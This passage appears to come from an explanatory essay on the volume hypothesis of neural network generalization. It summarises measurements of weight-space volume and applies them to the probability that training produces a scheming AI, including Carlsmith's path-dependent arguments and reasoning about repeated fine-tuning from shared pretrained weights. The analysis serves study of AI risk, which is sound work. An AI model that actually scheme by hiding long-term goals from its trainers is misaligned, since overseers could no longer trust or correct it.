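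Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the results differed because of the amount of training data. They studied networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1, so volume is a count of weight settings. The smallest network has 75,958 weights and 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ settings, far too many to check individually.

They estimated the counts with the *Wang–Landau algorithm*, a random walk over the settings. At each step, the algorithm proposes flipping a few weights and calculates the new accuracy on training and test images. It always accepts a move to a combination of accuracies that it estimates to be rarer. It accepts a move to a more common combination with a probability equal to the estimated count for the current combination divided by that for the new one. After each step, it raises its estimate for the combination it is in, which makes further visits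 less likely. Once it visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts. The longest calculation took 645 hours.

The table compares the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training images with the average accuracy after gradient descent. It covers only the smallest of the three networks. The last column divides the error rate of random sampling by that of gradient descent.

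| Images | Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

Across all three networks and both kinds of images, the advantage of gradient descent was 17 to 30 percentage points with 30 examples, but only 5 to 14 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data increase. The trend had exceptions. For the deeper network on digits, the advantage fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6.

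The trend also depends on how one measures the advantage. In the smallest network on digits, the gap in accuracy halved, but random sampling went from making 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent to 2.2 times as many. When training used small random batches instead of the whole dataset at each step, this ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. Even with 600 examples, training did better than random sampling in every case, so volume only partly predicted the result.

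### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Random sampling isn't feasible for a language model, so Scherlis and Belrose measure the volume around a trained network. They define its *local volume* as the probability that a random initialization lands in the surrounding region where the network's predictions stay nearly the same. To estimate this volume, they move away from the trained weights in many random directions and record how far they get in each before the predictions differ by more than a set amount.

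The volume is difficult to estimate because a few rare directions can dominate the result. In n dimensions, a direction's contribution is proportional to the nth power of how far it extends. For an image network with 3.4 million weights, a direction that extends 1% further than another contributes about 10¹⁴⁷⁰⁰ times as much. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flatter directions more often and correct for this in the average. This raised their estimates considerably, but they don't know how close the estimates are to the true volumes.

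The estimated local volume for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, is 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. Training may still have been likely to produce such a model, just as shuffling a pack of cards always produces some order, even though any particular order is extremely improbable. The estimates are more useful for comparing networks.

In one comparison, a poisoned image network that did badly on new images had a smaller local volume than a normally trained one. This fits the volume hypothesis, but the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training. Its volume became the smaller one only after about 30,000 steps, when its performance on new images also became much worse. Both networks came from training, so the comparison doesn't test how often ordinary training would find each kind.

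Measuring the volume around one trained network can also miss most of the relevant volume, because it doesn't show how many similar regions exist elsewhere. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that many small minima of the same kind can have more total volume than one large minimum. For instance, 1,000 minima with a volume of 1 each have ten times the total volume of a single minimum with a volume of 100.

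Counting all the regions still wouldn't be enough, because local volume measures the region where training ends, not the set of starting points that lead there. As with the two wells, making a minimum sharper shrinks its low-loss region, but gradient flow reaches it just as often if its basin stays the same.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the initial probability of the starting points that lead to a given behaviour, which they note is almost exactly the probability that training produces it. They propose using the training Jacobian, but it describes training only near a single run and takes a lot of computation even for small networks. Nobody has yet measured the initial probability of scheming in this way.

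### Training that starts from a pretrained model

A network with random weights can't plan, so it can't scheme. If a model becomes a schemer, this might happen only after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Companies then train the model further, for example by rewarding good answers. Several of these later runs can start from the same weights, so the initialization distribution for this stage may be a single point.

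In the example with 100 minima, suppose the later stage starts in the basin of the one minimum that isn't a schemer. Gradient flow then never produces a schemer, although 30% of random starting points would lead to one. In practice, later runs from the same model can differ because of the order of the data, the choice of batches and randomness in the model's answers. If these differences carried 5% of runs into other basins, the probability of a schemer would be at most 5%.

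Carlsmith discusses two arguments for scheming that take into account the path training follows. A model might acquire a long-term goal before it understands its training, and begin to scheme once it does. Or training might turn a model with imperfect goals into a schemer because a schemer's goal is the closest one to the model's current goals that gets the highest reward. The objection from physics concerns volume, so it doesn't apply to these arguments, which depend on where training starts and how it changes the model.

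Sharing a pretrained model also affects what a company can learn from repeated runs. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its next model will be a schemer, and it runs the later training ten times from the same pretrained model. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one schemer would be about 97%. But if the pretrained weights alone determined the outcome, either all ten would be schemers or none would, and the chance would still be 30%. The company can't tell which case is closer to the truth by counting possible goals, but it could learn something about it by training several models from different random weights and comparing them.
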